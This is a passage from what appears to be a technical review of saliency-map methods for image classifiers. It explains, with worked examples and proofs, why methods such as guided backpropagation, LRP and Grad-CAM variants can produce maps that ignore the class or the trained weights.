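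In one example, Sixt and colleagues used the LRP variant that passes back only positive contributions to compute VGG-16 maps of a single image for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the absolute differences between them added up to 0.000371 (the L1 norm of the difference). They suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because images in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet usually contain objects of only one class. If a photograph shows only a cat, a map that highlights the cat looks reasonable whichever class it is meant to explain.

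### Where class information gets lost

Discarding negative signals appears to be a major cause. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, compared the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes on VGG-16. They tested methods that discard negative signals or make them positive, and versions that keep both signs. The table gives the average correlation between the two classes' maps over PASCAL VOC07, a set of photographs that often contain several kinds of object. A value near 1 means that the map hardly changes with the class.

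| Method | Negative signals discarded or made positive | Both signs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation (plain gradient when both signs are kept) | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| RectGrad, which passes on only signals above a threshold | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| LRP | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.03 |

Keeping both signs lowered the correlation for every method. The Grad-CAM row shows that the problem can arise without a modified backward pass. Grad-CAM uses the true gradient, and keeping both signs changes only how it combines the grids of the last layer.

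Khakzar and colleagues also used a pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest value lies on the right object. With a separate map for each class in the picture, Grad-CAM hit 74.1 per cent of the time. When they used the top class's map for every object, the figure fell to 48.9 per cent, so the separate maps pointed to different objects. For guided backpropagation the figures were 48.7 and 47.5 per cent, so its separate maps were hardly more useful than one map for all the classes.

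The evidence is mixed on whether the plain gradient is sensitive to class. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial that compares seven methods on the same image, reports that saliency methods are widely insensitive to class but names the gradient and SmoothGrad as exceptions. Khakzar and colleagues, however, thought that the gradient maps for different classes still looked alike in many images, even though their average correlation was moderate. They did not resolve this conflict with earlier work.

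An average distance between maps can also be misleading. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) examines deep Taylor decomposition, a relevance method closely related to LRP. For some images, the maps for two classes were almost identical. For others, the map for a class with a negative logit was zero everywhere. These blank maps raise the average distance between the two classes' maps, although they don't show which pixels matter for the class.

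Grad-CAM does well when the highest and lowest classes are compared, but less well when the classes are close competitors. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) compared the maps for a network's two most likely classes by measuring the overlap between their top 5 per cent of pixels. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50 per cent. This standard is lenient, because two unrelated maps would overlap by only about 5 per cent. Most of the five methods tested, all based on class activation maps like Grad-CAM's, failed to distinguish the two classes across four convolutional architectures and two datasets.

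The choice of classes may explain part of the disagreement over Grad-CAM. The two most likely classes for a photograph of a terrier may both be dog breeds, and the network could use the same head and fur to identify both. Correct maps would then overlap heavily, so a high overlap between similar classes is weak evidence against a method. But Williamson and colleagues report that the overlap persisted for unrelated classes. Grad-CAM's maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights, so a map can depend on what the network has learned and still fail to show why the network scored one likely class above another.

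## Why does an untrained network produce a map that looks sensible?

An untrained classifier has not learned to distinguish one object from another, so if its saliency map shows a bird, the bird must come from the image, the architecture or the saliency method. Adebayo and colleagues compared the effect with edge detection and worked out two simple cases in which a recognisable picture appears without any learning.

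### Maps that resemble an edge detector's output

An edge detector marks the places in an image where the brightness changes sharply. A simple one slides the filter $(-1, 0, 1)$ along each row, subtracting each pixel's left neighbor from its right neighbor. On a row with the values 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, the results for the four inner pixels are 0, −0.5, −0.5 and 0. A second filter does the same down each column, and the detector combines the sizes of the two differences into one picture. Its output depends only on the image, so changing a classifier's weights or training labels cannot affect it.

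Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output with the maps that common saliency methods produced for the trained Inception v3 on three images. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. The most similar maps, as measured by SSIM, came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps also changed least in the randomization tests.

Adebayo and colleagues also altered the input by multiplying photographs by the output of an edge detector, which blacks out everything except the edges. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the maps of these edge-only images looked much like the maps of the full photographs. They took this as an illustration that saliency methods in general mostly use an image's edges, but they report the similarity only for those two methods. A less damaging explanation is that the classifier itself relies on edges,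 in which case a correct map would hardly change either.

People easily mistake an edge picture for an explanation because the edges often belong to the object the label names. In a photograph of a bird against the sky, an edge detector marks the beak, the eye and the outline of the wings, and it would mark the same edges if the classifier had predicted "banjo". A viewer who knows that the classifier predicted "junco" recognises the features a person would use and assumes the classifier used them too. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias.

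### A gradient that draws edges without training

The one-layer example uses a network with a single 3 by 3 filter. The filter slides over a greyscale image, a ReLU removes the negative responses, and the network adds up everything that remains (sum-pooling):

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j}\text{ReLU}(z_{ij}), \qquad z_{ij} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} w_{km}\,x_{i+k,\,j+m}$$

Each pixel away from the border lies in nine of the filter's windows, one centred on the pixel itself and one on each of its eight neighbours. If the unit for a window is active, raising the pixel changes the output at a rate equal to the filter weight that falls on the pixel. If the unit is inactive, the pixel has no effect through that window. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The gradient is then

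$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i-k,\,j-m}\,w_{km}$$

(The 2018 paper has plus signs in the indices of $a$ because it defines convolution with the filter turned around.)

The pixel values affect the gradient only by determining which of the nine nearby units are active, so one filter can produce at most $2^9 = 512$ different values in the map. Where the image is uniform, all nine units are in the same state, and the gradient is either the sum of the filter's weights or zero. Near an edge, some units can switch state, which changes the gradient.

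Take a filter with three identical rows, $(-2, 0, 3)$, and an image whose brightness drops from 1 to 0.5 between two columns. All rows of the image are the same, so one is enough to show what happens. The columns below come from the middle of a wider image.

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Filter response | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
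| Unit active? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | −6 | −6 | 3 | 3 |

In column 4, for instance, the filter covers a 1 on its left and a 0.5 on its right, so its response is $3 \times (-2 + 1.5) = -1.5$, which the ReLU sets to zero. A pixel in column 3 is on the left of the windows centred on column 4, which are inactive, and on the right of those centred on column 2, which are active. Only the weight 3 contributes, once for each of three rows, so the pixel's value in the map is 9. The map is 3 everywhere except in a band of four columns at the edge.

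Nothing in this calculation required training. If a new random draw reversed the sign of every weight, the active and inactive units would swap, and the gradient would become 0, 0, 6, 6, −9, −9, 0, 0. The numbers would be different, but the band would still be in the same four columns, and someone looking at the two heatmaps would see the same edge.

However, the filter is an unreliable edge detector. With the weights $(-2, 0, 3)$, a step up from 0.5 to 1 leaves every unit active, so the map is flat and doesn't show the edge. A step down from 1 to 0.7 doesn't show either, because it is too small to switch any unit off. A step from 1 to 0.1 gives the same 9, 9, −6, −6 as the step from 1 to 0.5, although a normal edge detector would respond almost twice as strongly to the larger step. If all the weights are positive, no edge appears in the map of any ordinary image.

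Adebayo and colleagues computed gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation maps for a network of this kind, and the maps looked like the output of an edge detector. They attribute this to the convolutional structure, and tentatively suggest that something similar happens when many such layers are stacked.

### When the image is part of the map

Gradient times input and integrated gradients can show the object for a simpler reason. Both methods end by multiplying by the image or by its difference from a baseline. For a linear model with weights $w$, the integrated gradients map is $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w$. (The extra half in the 2018 paper comes from a stray $\alpha$ inside the integral.) With random weights, this model's gradient map is white noise, while its integrated gradients map is a noisy copy of the image.

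The image stays visible in the heatmap because the eye averages over neighbouring pixels. Suppose the gradient consists of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, whose average absolute value is about 0.8. In an area where every pixel has the value 0.8, the absolute scores (gradient times pixel value) average about 0.64. In an area where every pixel has the value 0.2, they average about 0.16. The first area therefore looks four times as bright as the second in the heatmap, as it does in the photograph.

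The effect is strongest where the background is zero, as in MNIST, because those pixels stay blank whatever the gradient. Which parts disappear depends on the choice of pixel scaling and baseline. If the software scales pixels to run from −1 to 1 and uses zero as the baseline, mid-grey areas vanish, while black and white areas both stand out. A white baseline removes the white areas. These choices alter the shape visible in the map without changing what the network has learned.

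To test how strongly the image dominates, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's gradients with random vectors. For each ImageNet photograph $x$, they drew two vectors, $u$ and $v$, and compared $x\odot u$ with $x\odot v$ while increasing the noise, trying both truncated normal and uniform distributions. The image dominated the products even when $u$ and $v$ differed drastically. They concluded that methods that approximate gradient times input could be returning mostly the input whenever the gradient looks like noise, as it often does.

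This effect preserves only the sizes of the scores, not their signs. If the random numbers are equally likely to be positive or negative, the correlation between the two signed products averages zero, which fits the near-zero signed correlation for integrated gradients on Inception v3.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) gives the same explanation for a wider group of methods. It notes that the factor $x - \bar{x}$ does not depend on the network's parameters and also appears in DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, a related method. But this factor alone does not make two maps look alike. If a trained network's gradient is zero everywhere except on a bird's beak, the product of the gradient and the factor shows only the beak, and after randomization it would show the whole picture. The image dominates both maps when the gradients before and after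 randomization are spread over the whole image without a clear pattern.

### What the architecture contributes

Random filters are not useless filters. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, studied a network that applies a filter at every position, squares the responses and adds up those in each neighbourhood. They asked which image patch of a given overall strength would excite one of these sums most. If the filter is allowed to wrap around at the border, the answer is almost always a regular pattern of stripes,

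$$x[m,s] = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{n}\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi m v}{n} + \frac{2\pi s h}{n} + \varphi\Big)$$

where $n$ is the width of the patch and $v$ and $h$ set the spacing and direction of the stripes. The best stripes are those at the strongest frequency in the filter, even when the filter is random.

A convolution multiplies each frequency in the image by its strength in the filter, and squaring gives the most weight to the largest of these products. Suppose a filter has a strength of 3 at one frequency and 2 at another. A patch with a share $s$ of its energy at the first frequency and the rest at the second produces a response proportional to $9s + 4(1-s)$, which is largest when $s = 1$. The response doesn't depend on the offset $\varphi$, which sets where the stripes begin. A random network of this design is therefore already selective for certain patterns and tolerant of small shifts, and both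 properties help in recognising objects.

Saxe and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the outputs of such random networks. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, the best version was 95.2 per cent accurate, compared with 94.4 per cent for a trained convolutional network from earlier work. Learning mattered more on grey CIFAR-10 images, where the best random features gave 53.2 per cent accuracy, the best trained features 59.5 per cent, and raw pixels only 28.2 per cent. Using the same random filter at every position, instead of a different one at each, added 3.8 percentage points on grey NORB images and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, so part of the benefit came from convolution itself.

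In their workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues cited these results to support their idea that the architecture shapes what the lower layers pick up. They also cited Alain and Bengio's finding that a classifier reached 2 per cent error on MNIST using random features from a small convolutional network. In both experiments, however, a trained classifier used the random features. In full randomization the output layer is random too, so although the features still carry information about the image, no part of the network connects that information to the right class.

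The second line of evidence comes from image restoration. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, used a convolutional network $f_\theta$ that turns a fixed array of noise $z$ into an image. They gave it random weights $\theta$ and adjusted them to reproduce one damaged photograph $x_0$:

$$\min_\theta \|f_\theta(z) - x_0\|^2$$

With two million weights, the network could eventually copy the damage too. But it reproduced natural-looking structure much sooner than noise, so stopping early gave a cleaned-up picture. Shuffling the pixels of the target image made fitting much slower. On a standard set of nine noisy colour images, the method achieved a peak signal-to-noise ratio of up to 31.00 decibels (higher is better), compared with 31.42 and 30.26 for two popular methods that also need no pretraining.

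*Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) later narrowed down the source of the effect by studying a simpler generator whose spatial filters are fixed rather than learned. This generator also fitted a natural image much faster than noise. A review, *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022), explains that untrained networks of this kind rely on broad properties of images, such as smoothness, rather than details of a particular dataset.

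The deep image prior is an inexact parallel. Its weights start out random but are then fitted to the image that the network displays, whereas a randomized classifier is never fitted to anything. It also generates images instead of classifying them, and neither Ulyanov and colleagues nor Saxe and colleagues were studying saliency maps. Their experiments make it plausible that a random network's map contains real image structure, but they don't show that any particular map gets its structure this way.

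Nie and colleagues tested the effect of architecture more directly by removing the convolutions. They applied guided backpropagation to the same photograph using two random networks, a convolutional network with one hidden layer and a network in which every hidden unit was connected to every pixel. The first map showed a recognisable cat and the second showed only noise, so the difference came from the architecture.

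### How far the comparison with edges goes

In the one-layer network, unlike in real classifiers, every unit feeds the output with a weight of 1. The gradient that reaches each ReLU during backpropagation is never negative, so guided backpropagation discards nothing and produces the same map as the plain gradient. The example therefore cannot explain why guided backpropagation failed the randomization test on Inception v3 while the gradient passed.

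Giving each unit its own random output weight changes the gradient map even where the image is uniform. For one row of the filter, $(-2, 0, 3)$, with all units active, a pixel's gradient is 3 times the output weight of the unit on its left minus 2 times that of the unit on its right. If every output weight is 1, the gradient is 1 at every pixel. If the left and right weights are 1 and −1, the gradient is 5, and if they are −1 and 1, it is −5. A uniform area therefore becomes speckled, and the speckles can hide the edges. Nie and colleagues proved that the gradient map of such a network tends towards pure noise when it has many random filters, and their experiment with 256 filters was consistent with this. A noisy map fits the 2018 results on Inception v3 better than the one-layer case, in which the gradient map shows edges.

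Nie and colleagues found that in a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation produced a map that reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, which is closer to copying the image than to tracing its edges. In the trained VGG-16, the map of the same photograph was missing parts of the background, so the trained weights must have affected which parts remained.

A map's resemblance to edges does not prove that it ignores the model. The first layer of a trained image classifier typically contains filters that respond to edges, and the network may well identify a bird by its outline, in which case an accurate map would look like an edge picture. Binder et al. (2022) note that guided backpropagation and LRP have poor randomization results but clearly outperform several gradient methods in tests that cover up parts of the image. That would be surprising if the maps from guided backpropagation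 and LRP had nothing to do with what the classifier uses.

Some networks do use more than edges. *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?* (2023) set out to show that a network used pixels far from any edge. Guided backpropagation tends to emphasise edges whether or not they matter, so the researchers modified it to measure how the output responds to a small pattern added across a whole patch, instead of a change in a single pixel. They took the patterns from the main ways in which image patches vary, and kept the highest score over several patch sizes. The modified method marked areas away from the edges as important, but it still discards negative signals, so it could share guided backpropagation's insensitivity to the weights.

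A map can also be independent of the model without looking like an edge picture. A method that always drew a soft blob in the middle of the frame would cover the object in many photographs, and its SSIM with an edge detector's output could be low. You would have to change the network and recompute the map to see that the blob stays the same.

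## Why do some backpropagation methods ignore the network's later layers?

If a saliency map barely changes after the later layers are randomized, the method must lose those layers' influence as it works back to the pixels. Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation adds up a network's filters in a way that rebuilds the image, whichever class the map is for. Sixt and colleagues proved that a popular form of LRP multiplies many matrices without negative entries, which turns every signal towards the same direction. Both problems come from removing negative numbers, though the mathematics differs.

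### How guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

The first proof uses a small random network with one convolutional layer with ReLUs and a fully connected output layer. All weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

Consider one small patch of the image, written as a list $y$ of $p$ pixel values. Each of the $N$ filters $w_i$ covers this patch, and an output weight $v_i$ connects the filter's response there to the logit. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the filter is active on the patch ($w_i \cdot y > 0$) and 0 if it is not. Each method sends a different sum of filters back to the patch:

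- $\sum_i v_i\,a_i\,w_i$ for the true gradient;
- $\sum_i \max(v_i,0)\,w_i$ for DeconvNet;
- $\sum_i \max(v_i,0)\,a_i\,w_i$ for guided backpropagation.

Each sum has an average part, which grows in proportion to $N$, and a random part, which grows only with $\sqrt{N}$. With enough filters the average part dominates, unless it is zero.

For guided backpropagation it is not zero. The factor $\max(v_i,0)$ is never negative, and its average is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The other factor, $a_i w_i$, keeps only the active filters, which all point to the same side as the patch. Their sideways components cancel out, so their average points along the patch itself:

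$$\sum_i \max(v_i,0)\,a_i\,w_i \;\approx\; N\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

The effect appears with only four filters, $(3,1)$, $(-1,3)$, $(-3,-1)$ and $(1,-3)$, each a quarter turn from the one before. Their responses to the patch $(1,2)$ are 5, 5, −5 and −5, so only the first two are active. The average of those two is $(1,2)$, the patch itself, while the average of all four is $(0,0)$.

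The other two methods each lack one of the two ingredients. DeconvNet discards the negative output weights but includes the inactive filters, so its average is zero. The gradient leaves out the inactive filters but keeps both positive and negative output weights, which also average to zero. Only the random part remains, and Nie and colleagues proved that the maps from both methods approach Gaussian noise.

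The last step adds the overlapping patches back together. Nie and colleagues state the result as

$$M_{\text{GBP}}(x) \approx x$$

The class does not appear in this formula, and neither do the weights. A different random draw would give nearly the same map.

The copy is exact only if all patches have the same length $\|y\|$, as the proof assumes. Patches in a real image differ in length, so dividing by $\|y\|$ scales dark patches up and bright ones down. The effect is easy to work out for one row of pixels with patches three pixels wide.

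| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Map (up to scale) | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.85 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The bright area is four times as bright as the dark one, but both have the same score away from the edge, so only the edge stands out. The formula in the proof therefore describes a copy of the image with its local contrast evened out, which may be one reason guided maps look so much like edge drawings.

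### Why small filters matter

To keep the error in the average below $\epsilon$, Nie and colleagues need roughly $p/\epsilon^2$ filters, where $p is the number of values each filter covers, ignoring some slower-growing factors. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours has $p=27$, so an error of 0.1 requires a few thousand filters at most. If every hidden unit takes a whole colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as input, $p$ is 150,528, and the same error requires about 15 million units.

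This explains why the map from a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units was noise. Even with the image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and the hidden layer increased to 70,000 units, the map was less clear than the one from a convolutional network with only 64 filters.

### Pooling, depth and trained weights

Max pooling makes DeconvNet behave much like guided backpropagation. DeconvNet sends the signal only to the unit with the largest activation in each pooling window. That unit is usually active, so pooling removes most of the inactive filters from the sum. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to their random network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognisable cat. The two methods still differ because a window may contain no active unit, or several of which only one receives the signal. Nie and colleagues suggest that these cases produce the odd texture in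 DeconvNet's maps.

Adding layers changes this result little. In a deep random network, the signal passes through many random weights before it reaches the first convolutional layer. If the layers are wide, the signal's entries behave approximately like independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, like the output weights in the small network, so the rest of the proof still applies. Guided backpropagation also gave recognisable pictures on versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with random weights. The ResNet-50 maps had an additional grid-like texture, which Nie and colleagues tentatively attribute to the skip connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past some of the layers).

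The theorem assumes independent random weights, so it does not directly cover trained networks. For these, Nie and colleagues offer a two-part argument. First, trained filters respond only to certain patterns, such as edges, and a patch that activates none of them drops out of the map. The map is then a partial copy of the image, with the convolutional layers determining which parts remain. Second, they argue that every unit in VGG-16's first fully connected layer has almost the same guided map. If that is true, the output weights can only combine nearly identical maps.

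The second step has weaker support. The evidence is that the weights for two units had very similar histograms, but two lists of weights can have the same histogram and still differ greatly. For example, $(1,2,3)$ and $(3,1,2)$ contain the same numbers, but units with these weights respond most strongly to different inputs.

Their experiments with partly trained networks are more convincing. They loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the input up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the guided map. Loading layers beyond the first layer of the last convolutional block made almost no difference. They also randomized one layer at a time. A random first layer blurred the map, a random layer in the third block brought back much of the background, and a random layer in the fifth block left the map clean.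 The map therefore depends mainly on the early layers, as the theory predicts.

### How a positive rule loses the output layer

Guided backpropagation applies a ReLU to the signal itself. The $z^+$ rule of LRP leaves the signal alone and removes the negative contributions from each layer's weights. It gives each unit a share of the relevance from above in proportion to its positive contribution:

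$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{\max(w_{ij}h_j,\,0)}{\sum_k \max(w_{ik}h_k,\,0)}\;R_i$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of lower unit $j$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight into upper unit $i$, and $R$ is relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition uses this rule for every layer that follows a ReLU. The rule is equivalent to excitation backpropagation, another method for finding the image regions behind a prediction. It is also equivalent to LRP with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, which is explained below.

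The fractions for one layer form a matrix $Z$ with one column per upper unit. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1. The backward pass multiplies a vector $v$ by the matrices of all the layers, giving $Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,v$, where $v$ contains the logit at the position of the chosen class and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose each layer has two units and every matrix has the columns $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. The first upper unit then passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first lower unit, and the second passes 40 per cent. Multiplying the matrix by itself shows where relevance ends up after several layers.

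| Number of layers | All relevance starts at the first unit | All relevance starts at the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

Each additional layer shrinks the gap between the two cases to 30 per cent of its previous size. After four layers the gap is less than 0.01, and after eight it would be less than 0.0001. If the two units are the logits for "cat" and "dog", the two classes have almost the same map. A larger logit multiplies every value in the map, but this difference disappears when software scales the heatmap to its own maximum.

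A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one another has rank 1. It can be written as $c\,\gamma^T$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are two lists of numbers. Multiplying it by any signal $v$ gives

$$c\,\gamma^T v = (\gamma^T v)\,c$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the pattern in the map comes from $c$, and $v$ can change only the size and sign of the result.

Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank 1 under these conditions:

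- the matrices themselves approach a limit, and their sizes stay bounded;
- no matrix has a column of zeros, and neither does the limit;
- no two columns of the limit are orthogonal, which for non-negative columns means that they have no non-zero row in common.

The last condition excludes a network in which no two upper units take input from the same lower unit. Relevance from different upper units would never mix in such a network, so it could not become more alike.

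The proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns of the product. Each multiplication replaces the columns with positive mixtures of the old ones. A positive mixture always lies between the columns it combines, so the largest angle can never grow. The last step is to show that this angle must converge to zero outside the excluded cases.

Negative entries remove this guarantee. A matrix with the columns $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$ rotates every signal by the same angle, so two signals that start at right angles stay at right angles after any number of such layers.

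A real network has a finite number of layers, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so Sixt and colleagues simulated products of random matrices with the same sizes as VGG-16's layers. The products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially to a single direction and reached it, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications.

Mixing is slower in convolutional layers because each unit passes relevance only to nearby positions. Filters of 1 by 1 pixel don't mix positions, so the signals converge separately at each one. Overlapping 3 by 3 filters gradually spread the convergence across the image. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3 by 3 filters can cover most of it.

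### Measuring convergence in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested how far this happens in practice on a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each experiment used 200 validation images.

They introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence. It leaves the trained network as it is and replaces the backward signal at one layer with two random vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$. The method then carries both down through the layers, and at each layer one calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

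$$s_{\cos}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A value of 1 means the two signals point in the same direction, so the choice of starting vector no longer matters. Unlike the cascade, the measure shows at which layers the information disappears.

The median similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method measured except basic LRP and DeepLIFT, although one LRP setting converged less strongly on VGG-16. For the $z^+$ rule, it was within a millionth of 1 even on the six-layer network, so the problem is not limited to very deep networks.

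For convolutional layers, the cosine was calculated separately at each position, so a value of 1 shows that the two signals have the same pattern at each position. They could still differ in how much relevance each position receives.

LRP is a family of rules, and not all of them behave like $z^+$. The $\alpha\beta$ rule splits each layer's matrix into its positive and negative parts and weights them separately:

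$$R_{\text{lower}} = (\alpha Z^+ - \beta Z^-)\,R_{\text{upper}}, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ the negative part vanishes, which gives $z^+$.

| LRP setting | Does the signal converge? |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | No. It equals gradient times input in networks of ReLUs and max pooling. |
| $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | Yes, among the fastest of the methods tested |
| $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | Yes, although it keeps some negative contributions |
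| $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$ | Considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16, with noisier maps |

Keeping some negative contributions is therefore not enough. The settings $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ were the most common choice in practice, and they still converged.

The weight-randomization results on VGG-16 agree with this measure. Sixt and colleagues randomized the layers starting from the output and used SSIM to compare the new maps with the originals. Maps from the methods that converge stayed close to the originals even after some of the convolutional layers were randomized, while the other methods' maps changed. The methods split into the same two groups on ResNet-50. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of an entire map, because a random output layer can make the logit negative. Sixt and colleagues counted a reversed map as similar to the original, which is reasonable because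 the pattern had not changed.

PatternAttribution, which also failed, needs a separate explanation. It tries to distinguish signal from noise in each layer's input by estimating a "pattern" for every unit from the data, and multiplies the unit's weights by this pattern on the backward pass. If $\text{cov}[h]$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's input, the pattern for a unit with weights $w$ is

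$$a = \frac{\text{cov}[h]\,w}{w^T\text{cov}[h]\,w}$$

Multiplying any vector by a covariance matrix pulls it towards the direction where the data vary most, so the patterns of different units tend to resemble one another. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that PatternAttribution converges, because multiplying patterns and weights entry by entry complicates the algebra. Their evidence comes from experiments with one set of patterns for VGG-16, in which the method converged exponentially, though more slowly than $z^+$.

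RectGrad also failed. As in guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, which signals it passes back depends on the signals themselves, so the backward pass is not a product of fixed matrices and the rank-1 theorem does not apply. For this group, Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues, which covers only guided backpropagation and DeconvNet.

### Why DeepLIFT does not converge

DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method that passed all of these tests. It carries positive and negative relevance in two separate streams, but the streams exchange relevance at every layer. For lower units whose activation is above its reference value, the positive stream is

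$$R^+_{\text{lower}} = (W^+)^T R^+_{\text{upper}} + (W^-)^T R^-_{\text{upper}}$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ contain a layer's positive and negative weights. The second term is positive because it multiplies two negative numbers. For example, if an upper unit counts against "cat" and a lower unit suppresses it, the lower unit counts in favour of "cat".

Sixt and colleagues tested whether this exchange prevents convergence by removing it from DeepLIFT. In the altered version, positive relevance passes only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. Each stream then becomes a chain of matrices, none of which has mixed signs. The theorem covers the positive stream directly and also the negative one, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. The altered DeepLIFT converged as fast as the $z^+$ rule. This is stronger evidence for the explanation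 than a comparison between different methods, because only one part of the rule changed.

Khakzar and colleagues ran similar controlled comparisons with other methods. They randomized VGG-16 from the last layer to the first and compared the maps of 1,000 ImageNet images. RectGrad and the $z^+$ rule were as insensitive to the randomization as guided backpropagation, but the versions of all three methods that keep both signs were sensitive to it.

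### The same problem in a single layer

A method can ignore the later layers even if it doesn't modify the backward pass. Khakzar and colleagues studied relatives of Grad-CAM that make the gradient information positive before adding up a layer's grids, a step called positive aggregation. Grad-CAM++ applies a ReLU to the gradients when it calculates the weights. FullGrad, which combines information from all the layers, takes absolute values.

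Suppose one grid is active on a cat and another on a dog, and their weights for the class "cat" are 2 and −1. Grad-CAM gives the cat a score of 2 and the dog −1, which its final ReLU sets to zero. If we use the absolute values of the weights instead, the cat scores 2 and the dog 1, so both are visible. If randomization changes the weights to −1 and 2, Grad-CAM's map moves from the cat to the dog, but the map with absolute weights still shows both animals. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a sum with positive weights cannot remove anything that the lower layers detect.

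In the experiments, adding an absolute value to Grad-CAM made its maps insensitive to randomization. Grad-CAM++ became less sensitive when applied to earlier layers, and FullGrad was also considerably insensitive. The least sensitive method was a version of Grad-CAM that took absolute values and summed the maps from all layers. The positive sum also makes maps from early layers look sharp and detailed, and people could mistake this for a more precise explanation.

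### Can one theory cover both mechanisms?

The image-recovery proof covers guided backpropagation and the rank-1 proof covers LRP's $z^+$ rule, but neither covers both methods. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose a single explanation for guided backpropagation, RectGrad, deep Taylor decomposition and LRP with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$. They call all four "negative filtering rules". Such a rule sets some terms in the ordinary backward pass to zero, so that the signal arriving at a layer aligns more closely with that layer's activations than the true gradient would.

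They measure success by input alignment, the cosine similarity between the map and the image. The first of their two theorems extends the result by Nie and colleagues, showing that in a random network with one hidden layer and many filters, every negative filtering rule approximately returns the input. The weights must have mean zero and be equally likely to point in any direction, but they need not be Gaussian.

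The second theorem shows that if a layer's weight vectors are orthogonal and have equal length, a signal that matches the layer's activations produces a result better aligned with the activations of the layer below than an independent random signal would. Alignment at one layer therefore helps alignment at the layer below. Randomizing an upper layer does not prevent this, because the rule aligns the signal with the random layer's activations just as it did with the trained layer's.

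Zheng and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by replacing the true gradient with each rule one layer at a time, starting from the output. The map resembled the image more closely as more layers used the rule. The resemblance was stronger in the random network than in the trained one, whose weight vectors were further from orthogonal and varied more in length. So the theory explains maps from random networks better than maps from trained ones.

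They also claim that their theory makes better predictions than the earlier ones, but their experiments do not fully establish this. In one experiment, maps aligned with the image about as well under a non-Gaussian distribution with no preferred direction as under a Gaussian one, and much less well under a distribution with preferred directions. They present these results as a failure of the earlier theory, but Nie and colleagues proved their result for Gaussian weights and made no prediction about other distributions.

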